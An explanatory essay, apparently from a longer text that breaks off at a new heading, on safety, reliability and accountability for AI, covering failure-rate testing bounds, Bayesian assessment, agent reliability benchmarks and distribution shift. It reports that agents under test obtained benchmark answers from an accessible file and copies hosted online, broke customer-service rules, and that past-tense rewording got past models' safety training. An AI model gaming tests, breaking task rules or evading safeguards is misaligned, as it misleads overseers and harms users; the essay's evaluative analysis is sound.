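# Safety, reliability and accountability as regulatory goals for AI, and how each is verified before deployment

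## What safety, reliability and accountability each ask of an AI system

Regulators require safety, reliability and accountability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system before it takes on work in which mistakes do serious damage, such as driving a vehicle, reading a medical scan or sifting job applications. *Safety* is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, judged for the whole system in the setting where it is used. *Reliability* is the probability that the system performs its specified function under stated conditions for a stated time or number of uses. *Accountability* means that an identified party must explain the system's behaviour, submit to checks and bear consequences for what the system does.

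Reliability is always judged against a specification. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) describes a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not fail, because they were not designed to stop a car in that distance. Safety means avoiding losses that people refuse to accept, whether or not a specification mentions them. Accountability concerns the people and organisations around the system, so inspecting the system itself may not show whether anyone answers for it.

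### One shuttle, three shortcomings

An AI system can be reliable but unsafe if its requirements permit dangerous behaviour. Suppose a driverless shuttle is required to pass stationary vehicles at normal speed whenever the opposite lane is clear for sixty metres, and it does so correctly ten thousand times in a row. Many of the stationary vehicles on its route are buses, and passengers who have just got off walk out in front of them. Sooner or later the shuttle hits someone, even though its sensors work and its code follows the requirement. The requirement should have ruled out passing a stopped bus at normal speed.

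Suppose the shuttle instead stops whenever its software is uncertain, even for a plastic bag or heavy rain, and so injures nobody but completes only four runs in ten. This shuttle is safe but unreliable, with two qualifications. First, stopping is itself hazardous in some places, such as on a level crossing or across the ambulance entrance. Second, the figure of four in ten depends on how the engineers defined the shuttle's function. The shuttle fails on most runs if its function is "carry passengers to the hospital", but succeeds on nearly all of them if its function is "carry passengers to the hospital or stop safely". The looser definition may be legitimate. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that when an AI system detects that its reasoning lacks support, and abstains or hands over to a person, engineers should count that as a success. Readers still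 need to see the definition of failure to interpret a reliability figure.

A third shuttle completes its runs and avoids collisions. But it keeps no log of its sensor readings or software version, and the software company, the vehicle's owner and the hospital have never settled who operates it. One afternoon it brakes hard for a child, and a standing passenger falls and breaks a wrist. The shuttle was right to brake, but there is no log to show that, or to trace the fault if it had been wrong. With no agreed operator, the passenger also has nobody to ask for an explanation.

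### Why safety does not follow from reliable parts

Most engineers would see the problem with the third shuttle at once, but the problem with the overtaking shuttle is easier to miss. Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has worked hard to explain why. Engineers often assume that accidents will not happen if components or systems do not fail, which Leveson calls one of the most pervasive assumptions in engineering.

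The argument begins with the meaning of failure. A component fails when it does not do what its requirements ask. A component that does something harmful because its requirements ask for it has therefore not failed, and an accident can happen without a failure anywhere. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, is Leveson's main example. When the landing legs deployed during the descent, they produced spurious signals. Such noise was normal and expected. The software treated the signals as a sign that the craft had landed, which is what its engineers had understood them to mean, and it shut down the descent engines too early. The legs and the software each met their requirements, but the designers had not thought through what the two would do together. (Nobody was hurt. The crash counts as an accident because Leveson's definition covers any unplanned and unacceptable loss, including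 the loss of a spacecraft.)

Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as distinct from a component failure accident, in which a part breaks. Better parts or spare parts protect against breakage but not against interactions between parts that work. Leveson thinks interaction accidents are becoming more common because modern designs have grown too complex for their designers to foresee every interaction or test the whole thoroughly. Pan and colleagues describe a possible example in an AI product, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The action is wrong, although no single component seems to have failed.

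Even a system that is reliable as a whole can be unsafe. Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that produces chemicals without interruption while leaking toxic material into its surroundings. The plant's mission is to make chemicals, and its reliability is how well it fulfils that mission. Avoiding toxic leaks is a constraint on how it does so. Safety is part of the mission of some systems, such as air traffic control, but for most it is a constraint, and it can then conflict with reliability. A stronger pressure tank goes longer between failures, but when it bursts, the higher pressure does more damage. Constraints can also conflict with each other. For example, the doors of an automated train must stay shut unless the train is stopped at a platform, but they must open anywhere in an emergency.

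A system's safety also depends on its surroundings. Leveson's *Safety-III*, a later paper on healthcare, compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded shopping mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places but safe only in the desert. Reliability depends on context too, so the paper goes a little too far in concluding that only safety does. Reliability is a probability under given conditions, and a shuttle that works well in sunshine may work badly in snow. But the gun example shows that a change in who is nearby can make a safe system dangerous without changing its performance, as could happen to the shuttle if the city moved a bus stop.

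The same reasoning applies to organisations. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people, after sailing with its bow doors open. The crewman responsible for closing them was asleep. The first officer, who normally stayed to make sure they were closed, had gone to the wheelhouse to keep the ship on schedule. The captain could not see the doors from there, and the designers had fitted no indicator light. The car deck had no dividers, so the water ran to one side as the ship turned. In Leveson's reading, the people responsible for ship design, harbour design, cargo, passengers and timetables each made sensible decisions given the information they had, but none of them could see the combined effect. Leveson therefore concludes that safety "is a system property, not a component property". *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*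 (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) adds that when safety is not an organisation's main goal, employees can do their jobs very reliably while compromising safety.

An AI model is only one component of a larger system. A developer can measure the accuracy of a driverless shuttle's model to several decimal places and still not know whether the shuttle is safe, because that also depends on its brakes, route, remote staff and bus stops.

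### How far the goals depend on one another

Leveson argues that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Few engineers dispute that it is insufficient, but the claim that it is unnecessary is more contentious. Ian Sommerville's textbook *Software Engineering*, as course notes from Central Connecticut State University summarise it, treats system reliability as essential for safety, though not enough.

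How closely reliability and safety are linked seems to depend on what happens when the system stops working. Huang and Safie's *Addressing Uniqueness and Unison of Reliability and Safety for a Better Integration* compares ice cream with rocket engines. Reliable ice cream has the right flavour and colour, while safe ice cream is not toxic, so the two properties barely overlap. In a rocket engine, most hazards come from part failures, and a loss of thrust immediately puts the astronauts in greater danger. Even so, the paper treats reliability and safety as separate properties. A launch vehicle with one engine is generally more reliable than one with several, because it has fewer parts that can fail, but a vehicle with several engines that can keep flying after losing one is probably safer. Most road vehicles can pull over, so an unreliable shuttle bus is mainly a nuisance. An aircraft over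 the ocean has nowhere to stop, so reliability is very nearly a condition of its safety.

Maintenance engineers have offered data against Leveson's claim. Latino (2017), in *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, a post on a reliability consultancy's website, reports comments by the consultant Ron Moore, who has six sets of company data in which injury rates fall as plants run more effectively. This fits the common-sense view that smooth operation creates fewer emergencies, but it is weak evidence against Leveson's claim. Moore warns that correlation need not be cause, agrees that a reliable system can be unsafe, and defines reliability as a business's ability to deliver its product on time, at reasonable cost *and safely*. Because that definition includes safety, a business could hardly be reliable in his sense without also being safe.

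Some recent work on AI treats safety as part of reliability. Pan and colleagues want the definition of failure to include privacy breaches, unauthorised actions and unsafe use of software tools, and they treat weak governance as a further level at which reliability can fail. This approach lets one engineering programme cover both goals, but a good average can hide a rare disaster. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) counts safety among four dimensions of reliability but excludes it from the overall score and treats it as a separate, hard limit, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would look fine on average.

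The best-known official list of these properties is in the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of that framework, gives seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias.

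The accompanying diagram puts "valid and reliable" at the base, as a necessary condition of trustworthiness. Safety is one of several blocks above it, and "accountable and transparent" is a vertical box alongside because it relates to all the others. Leveson asks whether a system avoids losses, whereas NIST asks whether it deserves trust. A shuttle that keeps stopping and strands most of its passengers can therefore be safe in Leveson's sense without being trustworthy in NIST's, although the diagram, read literally, contradicts Leveson by implying that an unreliable shuttle cannot be safe. NIST also warns that the characteristics involve trade-offs and that trustworthiness is only as strong as the weakest of them. The framework is under revision, so the arrangement may change.

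The vertical box could be read as implying that accountability is only a means to the other two goals. Logs help engineers find faults, and a named operator who will be liable for an accident takes more care. If a shuttle could never hurt anyone and never missed a run, there would be little reason to read its logs. NIST partly supports this view, noting that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or secure, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque one is. The chapter defines transparency but never quite defines accountability, perhaps because accountability is hard to describe as a goal in its own right.

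This argument probably explains most of why engineers keep records, but it does not cover the passenger with the broken wrist, who wants an explanation and perhaps compensation. A lower rate of future falls provides neither. NIST makes a related point, that people often need transparency to obtain redress. The case for treating accountability as a separate goal is stronger still for a system that sifts job applications. A wrongly rejected applicant has suffered no injury that a safety engineer would normally record, and without an explanation may never learn of the error, in which case it is not counted as a failure either. Even if accountability is purely a means, test driving cannot show whether anyone keeps the logs or responds to complaints, so a regulator who wants accountability has to check for it separately.

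### The vocabulary of checking

*Self Declaration and Attestation*, a NIST presentation (Merkel, 2021), divides checking into four parts: requirement (how something should perform), determination (how we know that it does), attestation (who says that it does) and surveillance (whether it continues to do so).

The whole procedure is called *conformity assessment*, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for these terms, defines as the demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled. Its object can be a product, a process, an organisation or a person, so a certificate for the shuttle company's management system does not certify the shuttle. The result also can't be better than the requirements. The overtaking shuttle, for example, would conform to a standard that left out bus stops. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) gives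 the example of a coffee pot. If the aim is confidence in its electrical safety, a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element is not enough.

Engineers describe this gap by distinguishing *verification*, which checks that a system meets its written requirements, from *validation*, which checks that a system meeting them also serves its purpose in the real setting. The overtaking shuttle passes verification, and only validation could catch the mistake. (People also use "verification" loosely for the checking of any regulatory claim.) ISO/IEC defines the terms differently. It applies verification to claims about things that have already happened, such as test results, and validation to claims about an intended future use, which it confirms only as plausible. Under these definitions, much of what a regulator wants to know before a system enters service requires validation.

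Every such claim holds within an *operational domain* (engineers often say operational design domain), the conditions in which a system is approved to work. For the shuttle, these might be a named loop of streets, in daylight, without snow, below a certain speed. For a diagnostic tool, they might be adult patients and certain makes of scanner. Evidence from inside the domain does not apply to conditions outside it.

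It also matters who does the checking. First-party assessment, or self-assessment, comes from the maker; the EU AI Act calls it internal control. ISO/IEC also applies the label to assessment by outside consultants if they work on the maker's behalf and under its control. Second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, typically the customer. Third-party assessment comes from a body that is independent of the maker and has no user's interest in the product. The standard lists regulators as an example of a second party because they represent the interests of consumers and the public, so a regulator can be fully independent of the shuttle's maker and still not count as a third party.

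*Certification* is a formal statement by an independent body that a product meets the requirements. A maker can test its own product and declare that it conforms, but in the scheme StandardsPortal describes, it cannot certify the product. *Accreditation* is confirmation by an authoritative body that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do its work.

### The evidence each goal calls for

The basic evidence for reliability is a count of failures, together with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions, and a measure of exposure such as kilometres, hours or tasks. People often leave out the exposure. Recent AI mishaps include an airline chatbot that misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and a consultancy's report to the Australian government that contained apparently AI-generated references to nonexistent works. Pan and colleagues use such cases to classify the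 causes of failure but decline to calculate failure rates from them, because nobody knows how many conversations or reports went well.

Safety requires an argument about hazards, which are system states that can lead to a loss. Huang and Safie contrast hazard analysis with reliability analysis. Reliability analysis usually works from the bottom up. The analyst takes one part at a time, asks how it might fail, and assumes that everything around it works as specified. That assumption keeps the work manageable but hides interactions. Hazard analysis works from the top down. For the shuttle, it would begin with "the shuttle strikes a pedestrian" and trace back through every combination of events that could cause it, including those in which nothing breaks. A patient enough analyst would find the case involving the bus. Failure counts can support such an argument but not replace it, since a million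 faultless kilometres on roads without bus stops provide no evidence of how the shuttle behaves near one.

Accountability requires records and assigned duties. The records include logs of what the system did and under which software version, where its training data came from, and who decided to put it into service and why. Assigning duties means naming who may halt the shuttle, who investigates a fall, who responds to the injured passenger, and who pays. An assessor can test much of this before the first passenger boards by picking one hard stop from the trial runs and asking the named operator to explain it from the logs.

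## Measuring reliability by testing, and how many tests a failure rate needs

Suppose an AI system passes all 10,000 tests a company gives it. The system may never fail, or it may fail once in 100,000 uses and still be likely to pass all 10,000 tests. The company cannot tell which is true, but it can calculate how high the failure rate would have to be to make that result implausible.

### The zero-failure bound

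Let p be the probability that the system fails on one use, and n the number of tests. If the tests are independent of one another, the probability of passing them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

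p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the system would have had less than one chance in twenty of passing them all. For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 failures in 10,000 uses, which at a million uses a day allows 300 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, a company would need three million clean tests. Reaching the same bound takes more tests if the required confidence is higher or if a test fails. At 99% confidence, the bound after n clean tests is about 4.6/n. With one failure in n tests, the 95% bound is about 4.7/n.

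The arithmetic depends on the tests being independent, but real events often cluster. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements, occasions when a self-driving test car left autonomous mode, that four companies reported to California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance that independent events would produce, and Pony AI's had about three times. Waymo's cars had seemed to be improving slightly, but after allowing for the extra variance, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the trend from no trend. Test sets for language models can have a similar problem, because rewordings of one question are not independent tests.

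Someone also has to recognise each failure, which is harder when a chatbot gives subtly wrong legal advice than when a car hits a wall. The tests must be drawn from the conditions in which the system will be used, and often they are not.

### 275 million miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. The United States then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing three by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which a developer's cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years. Any substantial software update during that time would arguably restart the count.

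A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would probably fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. It would cause three deaths on average over that distance, so its chance of causing none is only one in twenty. A car ten times safer would pass about three times in four. Estimating the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. The random error in a count of N deaths is roughly the square root of N, so estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

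Less serious events take fewer miles to study because they happen more often. Kalra and Paddock put reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, and a car would need to drive 3.9 million miles without one to demonstrate a rate that low. This is one reason studies of robotaxis in service rely mostly on crashes and injuries. But a low injury rate is only indirect evidence about deaths, since a car could avoid most minor collisions and still handle a few deadly situations badly.

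### Why one failure in a billion hours is beyond testing

The same calculation gives impractically long test times for software on which lives continuously depend, such as an aircraft's flight controls. A common target in aviation is one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. The zero-failure bound then requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through the problem at NASA's Langley Research Center. Software does not wear out. It either contains a fault or does not, and one might think that a failure *rate* makes no sense for it. Their answer is that the world feeds the program a random stream of inputs, some of which trigger the fault, so failures still arrive at random. If each input has probability p of causing a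 failure, and the program handles K inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), or approximately 1 − e^(−Ktp)

Butler and Finelli consider a program that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At ten inputs a second, the program handles 360,000 inputs per flight, so its probability of failing on any one input must be below about 3 in 10¹⁵. At that rate, a single copy under test would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. Testing ten thousand copies in parallel would still take 114 years, and the equipment is so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies.

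Engineers have tried to get round this by recording how quickly a program's failure rate falls as they remove bugs, and extrapolating. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than one in a thousand after the sixth. Extending the trend, they found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the equivalent time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

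Running tests faster than real time helps only when the system receives inputs infrequently in use. If a program receives one input a day, and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives about 16 months of testing. Flight controls take ten or more inputs a second, so tests can run little faster than real time. An AI tool that reads medical scans is closer to the first case, because a computer can work through thousands of stored scans overnight. Finding enough scans with a known correct answer is probably harder.

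Butler and Finelli argue that the remaining option, redundancy, does not avoid the testing problem. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But nobody can establish independence at such low rates by experiment, they argue, because doing so takes as much testing as measuring the combined failure rate directly. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying failure rates this way for AI, because agents built on one model have a strong tendency to fail together.

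*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate, treating every value as equally plausible, and then watches the system run for t hours without failure. The probability that it will run for another s hours without failure is then t/(t + s). After a thousand hours without failure, the assessor can give even odds that the system will run for another thousand without failing, but only about one chance in a million that it will run for another billion. Littlewood and Strigini recalled in 2011 that they wrote the paper in response to requirements for failure probabilities below one in a billion per hour, or per cycle, in some safety-critical systems.

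Testing can still verify more modest targets. An emergency shutdown system allowed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands needs 30,000 simulated demands without a failure, which is expensive but possible. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at the standard's most demanding safety level, while another part states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

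### What prior evidence can add

Assessors usually know something about a system before testing begins. They may have design reviews, mathematical proofs about parts of the code, or experience with earlier products. Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine this knowledge with test results. The assessor first assigns a probability to each possible failure rate (the *prior*), then updates these probabilities using the test results. However, few people can state a complete prior that honestly reflects what they believe, and the choice of prior can determine the conclusion.

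*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for less. The assessor states only a partial belief, and the calculation then uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with it. Take an assessor who believes with probability θ that the software has no relevant faults at all, and has no view about how the remaining probability, 1 − θ, is spread. Let p\* be the highest failure rate the regulator will tolerate. The worst case puts all the remaining probability just above p\*, where the system is bad enough to matter but as likely as possible to have survived the tests. After n clean tests, the probability that the true rate exceeds p\* is therefore at most

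(1 − θ)(1 − p\*)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p\*)ⁿ]

An assessor with θ = 50% who wants this probability to be 5% or less needs about 2.9/p\* clean tests, almost the same as with no prior. With θ = 90%, the figure drops to 0.75/p\*, about a quarter as many. This reduces the driving example from 275 million miles to about 69 million, and the target of one failure in a billion hours from 340,000 years of testing to 85,000. At θ = 95% the assessor needs no tests, because the prior belief already meets the standard. Prior evidence can therefore add to what a feasible test programme shows, but for the most extreme targets it has to supply nearly all the confidence.

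The starting belief is harder to justify for learned systems. A short program with a mathematical proof behind it might have no faults at all, but an image classifier makes some errors on any realistic set of images. The assessor would have to start from a weaker belief, such as that the failure rate is probably no more than half the tolerated rate. Each test without a failure then does less to distinguish good systems from bad ones, so the assessor needs twice as many.

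A small doubt about a reliability claim can also greatly raise the estimated chance of failure. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000. Without test results, a strictly conservative assessor must assume that the system fails every time if the expert is wrong. The assessor therefore puts the chance of failure on the next demand at about 1%, a thousand times the expert's figure.

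The belief also needs supporting evidence. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) bases it on the operating record of earlier systems, which works only to the extent that those systems are similar to the new one. More often, the belief rests on evidence that the developers followed good practice. Povyakalo and Strigini observe that such evidence is often the only support for a claim that software will fail rarely enough, and that current knowledge of software engineering does not justify using it this way. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, still found that the amount of road testing needed can fall substantially when a vehicle's design gives strong grounds to expect safety beforehand, although some targets remain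 infeasible.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) shows that fixing the fault and restarting the whole test from zero after a failure, though a natural rule, is not always as cautious as it seems. Restarting gives no credit for earlier successes, but it also ignores the failure, which is evidence about the software's quality.

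### Why average accuracy hides inconsistent agents

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as searching the web or changing a booking. Agents fail far more often than flight controls, so testers rarely face the difficulty of measuring tiny failure rates. Developers usually report an agent's accuracy, the share of tasks it completes, but agents with the same accuracy can behave very differently.

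Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of runs. The first has a 90% chance of success on every run of every task, so its probability of succeeding on a task eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The second always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, so it completes 90% of the tasks eight times out of eight. The second agent is much easier to work with, because its operator can find the tasks it cannot do and avoid assigning them to it. Running each task only once would not distinguish the two agents, because both would score about 90%.

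To measure the difference, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk. The team used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. They ran each agent five times on each task and turned off the models' deliberate randomness where the provider allowed it.

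The twelve metrics fall under four headings. Consistency covers whether repeated runs give the same result, follow the same steps and use similar resources. A task's score for consistent results is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Robustness compares accuracy under normal conditions with accuracy after the team reworded the instructions, changed data formats or made tools fail in a fifth of calls. Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its actual success. The safety metrics, which don't count towards the overall score, measure how often the agent broke rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity, and how much harm the violations could do.

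Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the two years of releases. Princeton's results pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give the details for three of the models:

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
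| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

Nearly all of the improvement from 0.70 to 0.89 came from predictability, which may make the newer models look more reliable than they are. The predictability score is one minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so an agent that always claims to be 100% certain receives a score equal to its accuracy. Part of the gain in "reliability" could therefore reflect higher accuracy. Safety improved more clearly, with the share of tasks on which a model broke no rule rising from 36% for Claude 3 Haiku to 94% for GPT-5.5. The remaining violations averaged slightly worse than "medium" on the study's scale of harm, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind across all the models.

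GAIA shows less progress. Princeton University's *Benchmark: GAIA* lists accuracies from 13% to 79%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.85. The least accurate model scores 0.84 for consistency of results, level with the best. An agent that nearly always fails is also consistent, so the metric is informative only alongside accuracy. On both benchmarks, most agents handled broken tools well, but some still had trouble when a request was reworded. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at predicting which tasks they would get wrong. An operator needs that prediction to decide when a person should take over.

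The measurements have changed since the first version of the study. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the original formula for consistency of results gave a task zero unless all runs agreed. The researchers' newsletter post about that version, AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, gives a range of 30–75%, which predates the correction of the formula. The corrected range on GAIA is 0.58 to 0.84. The team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from an accessible file or from websites that host copies of the benchmark, and blocked access to both.

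Evidence on whether newer models are more reliable is incomplete. The final version added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all noticeably more accurate than their predecessors. Reliability improved a little on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. In late November 2026 the tracker still had no newer models, although companies had released several stronger ones. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page, which covers a related airline test, listed a best score of 80.0% on November 20. But that score is average accuracy, and OpenRouter uses the test to compare the companies that host models rather than the models. The newest agents may well be more consistent, since an agent with near-perfect accuracy has little room to be inconsistent.

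Five runs per task can expose gross inconsistency but are too few to establish a low failure rate. By the exact form of the zero-failure bound, an agent that succeeds five times out of five could still fail on as many as 45% of attempts. More runs of the same tasks wouldn't be enough either, because the bound requires tests drawn from the conditions of use. Rabanser and colleagues accept that nobody has yet defined those conditions for agents or agreed on what counts as a failure. An agent may encounter any web page or instruction, and may reach the right result by an unsafe route. They offer their metrics as a working measure until these definitions exist.

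### A proposal to certify AI statistically

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, object that the EU AI Act and similar frameworks require developers to show that a system's risk is acceptable but don't specify what level is acceptable. In their scheme, a public authority first sets a tolerated failure probability, δ, and the range of input variation, ε, within which the system must keep working. The developer then has to show that an upper bound on the failure rate is below δ, but doesn't have to reveal the model's internals.

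One example is an emergency braking system that must recognise pedestrians. The tester takes a picture that the model classifies correctly and generates many random variants, such as ones with added glare or scratches on the lens. For each variant, the tester records the highest score that the model gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, or do so after a mathematical transformation, the tester uses the curve to calculate how often the model would choose a wrong answer. The tester repeats this for many pictures, averages the results, and adds a margin for sampling error using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

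The small margin alone makes the proposed target unreachable. Levy and Perl set the maximum failure rate, δ, at one in a billion, as in aviation, and mention 99% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality requires ln(1/α)/(2m²) samples, where α is the permitted chance of error (here 1%) and m is the margin between the measured failure rate and δ. Even if the measured rate is zero, m can be no larger than δ, so the test needs at least 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples.

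| Tolerated failure rate | Clean tests needed (zero-failure bound, 99%) | Samples needed (Hoeffding, 99%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 460 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 230 million |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

At a million pictures a second, reaching the last figure would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl say the required sample size can be calculated in advance, but do not give it. They acknowledge that Hoeffding's bounds are conservative.

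The method relies even more on the assumption that the scores are normally distributed. On a normal distribution, an event with a probability of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the mean. A few thousand variants of a picture will contain nothing that far out, so testing whether their scores look normal gives little evidence about the tail of the distribution, which is the part that matters. The validation that Levy and Perl cite is much too coarse to support estimates of such small probabilities. On small networks, where an exact count was possible, the method came within 1% of the true figure. In a test with typing errors in text, it was off by at most 0.17 percentage points, which is 1.7 million times the proposed δ. Levy and Perl concede that the formal guarantee lapses when the scores are not normal, as often happens for language models given misspelt text, and that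 random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

Even if the statistics worked, the braking example would mislead in two ways. First, the procedure starts only from pictures that the model classifies correctly, so a detector that misses one pedestrian in a hundred in perfect conditions could still pass. Second, δ is a rate per hour of operation, but the method yields a probability per picture. At ten pictures a second, one failure in a billion hours means fewer than 3 failures in 10¹⁴ pictures if every misclassification counts as a failure. But a real braking system would combine many successive pictures, and errors on successive pictures are not independent. The case study reports no measured failure rate for any actual system, so it illustrates the procedure but doesn't show that a system can pass.

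These objections are weaker against the regulatory half of the proposal. How many failures to tolerate is a value judgement, and it is better for an authority to make it openly than for a developer to hide it in a test plan. Besides setting δ and ε, the authority would need to define a failure, say whether the rate is per use or per hour, choose a confidence level, and state where the operational domain ends and how often each condition occurs within it. Levy and Perl include such weights for glare, scratches and sensor noise, but somebody has to estimate them from real driving. If the tolerated rate were one in a thousand, counting failure-free tests would then be enough, without the bell curve.

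The authority would also need a rule for repeat applications, since Levy and Perl expect developers whose model fails to retrain it and apply again. At 95% confidence, a system just over the limit passes one time in twenty by luck. A developer who submits fourteen slightly different versions of such a system, each with a fresh set of tests, therefore has about an even chance of getting a certificate for at least one.

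## Why test results often do not hold in real use

Test conditions often differ from those of real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than a hundred experts, calls the result an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be afterwards. The report covers general-purpose AI, but hospitals have had the same problem with much simpler software. The gap has several causes, and a tester who deals with one can still be misled by another.

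### When conditions change

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data on which engineers built or tested a system and the data it meets in use. If testers know roughly how the conditions differ, they can put a limit on the damage. Let P(x) be the share of tests that involve situation x, Q(x) the share of real use that involves it, and f(x) the probability that the system fails in it. The tested failure rate is the sum of P(x)f(x) over all situations, and the rate in use is the sum of Q(x)f(x). If no situation is more than w times as common in use as in testing, then Q(x) ≤ w × P(x) for every x, and therefore

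failure rate in use ≤ w × tested failure rate

Suppose it rained on 5% of the driverless shuttle's test runs, and it rains on 20% of its runs in service. Then w is 4, and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in testing could rise to at most 4 in 1,000 in service, reaching that limit only if every failure happened in the rain. For a shuttle that passed all n of its tests, the zero-failure bound of 3/n becomes 3w/n, so the company needs four times as many tests for the same assurance.

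The bound becomes useless when w is large. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. A test with 99 American questions for every Ethiopian one would show an error rate of about 22%. For people who ask only about Ethiopia, the models' error rate would be 88%, but w is 100, so the bound would allow an error rate of up to 2,200%.

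Tests give no guarantee about situations they did not include, because P(x) is zero there and no value of w is large enough. If it never snowed during testing but snows on 1% of runs in service, the shuttle might fail on every snowy run, and no number of dry-weather test runs could rule out an overall failure rate of 1 in 100. The company can exclude snow from the operational domain only if somebody thinks of it, and nobody can list everything that people might type into a chatbot. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who got past language models' safety training simply by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

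The bound also assumes that the system is as likely to fail in a given situation in use as in testing. That is only true if testers describe situations finely enough. If the system was tested only in drizzle and meets a downpour in use, the downpour is a new situation, even though the test plan includes rain.

### Rare conditions and false alarms

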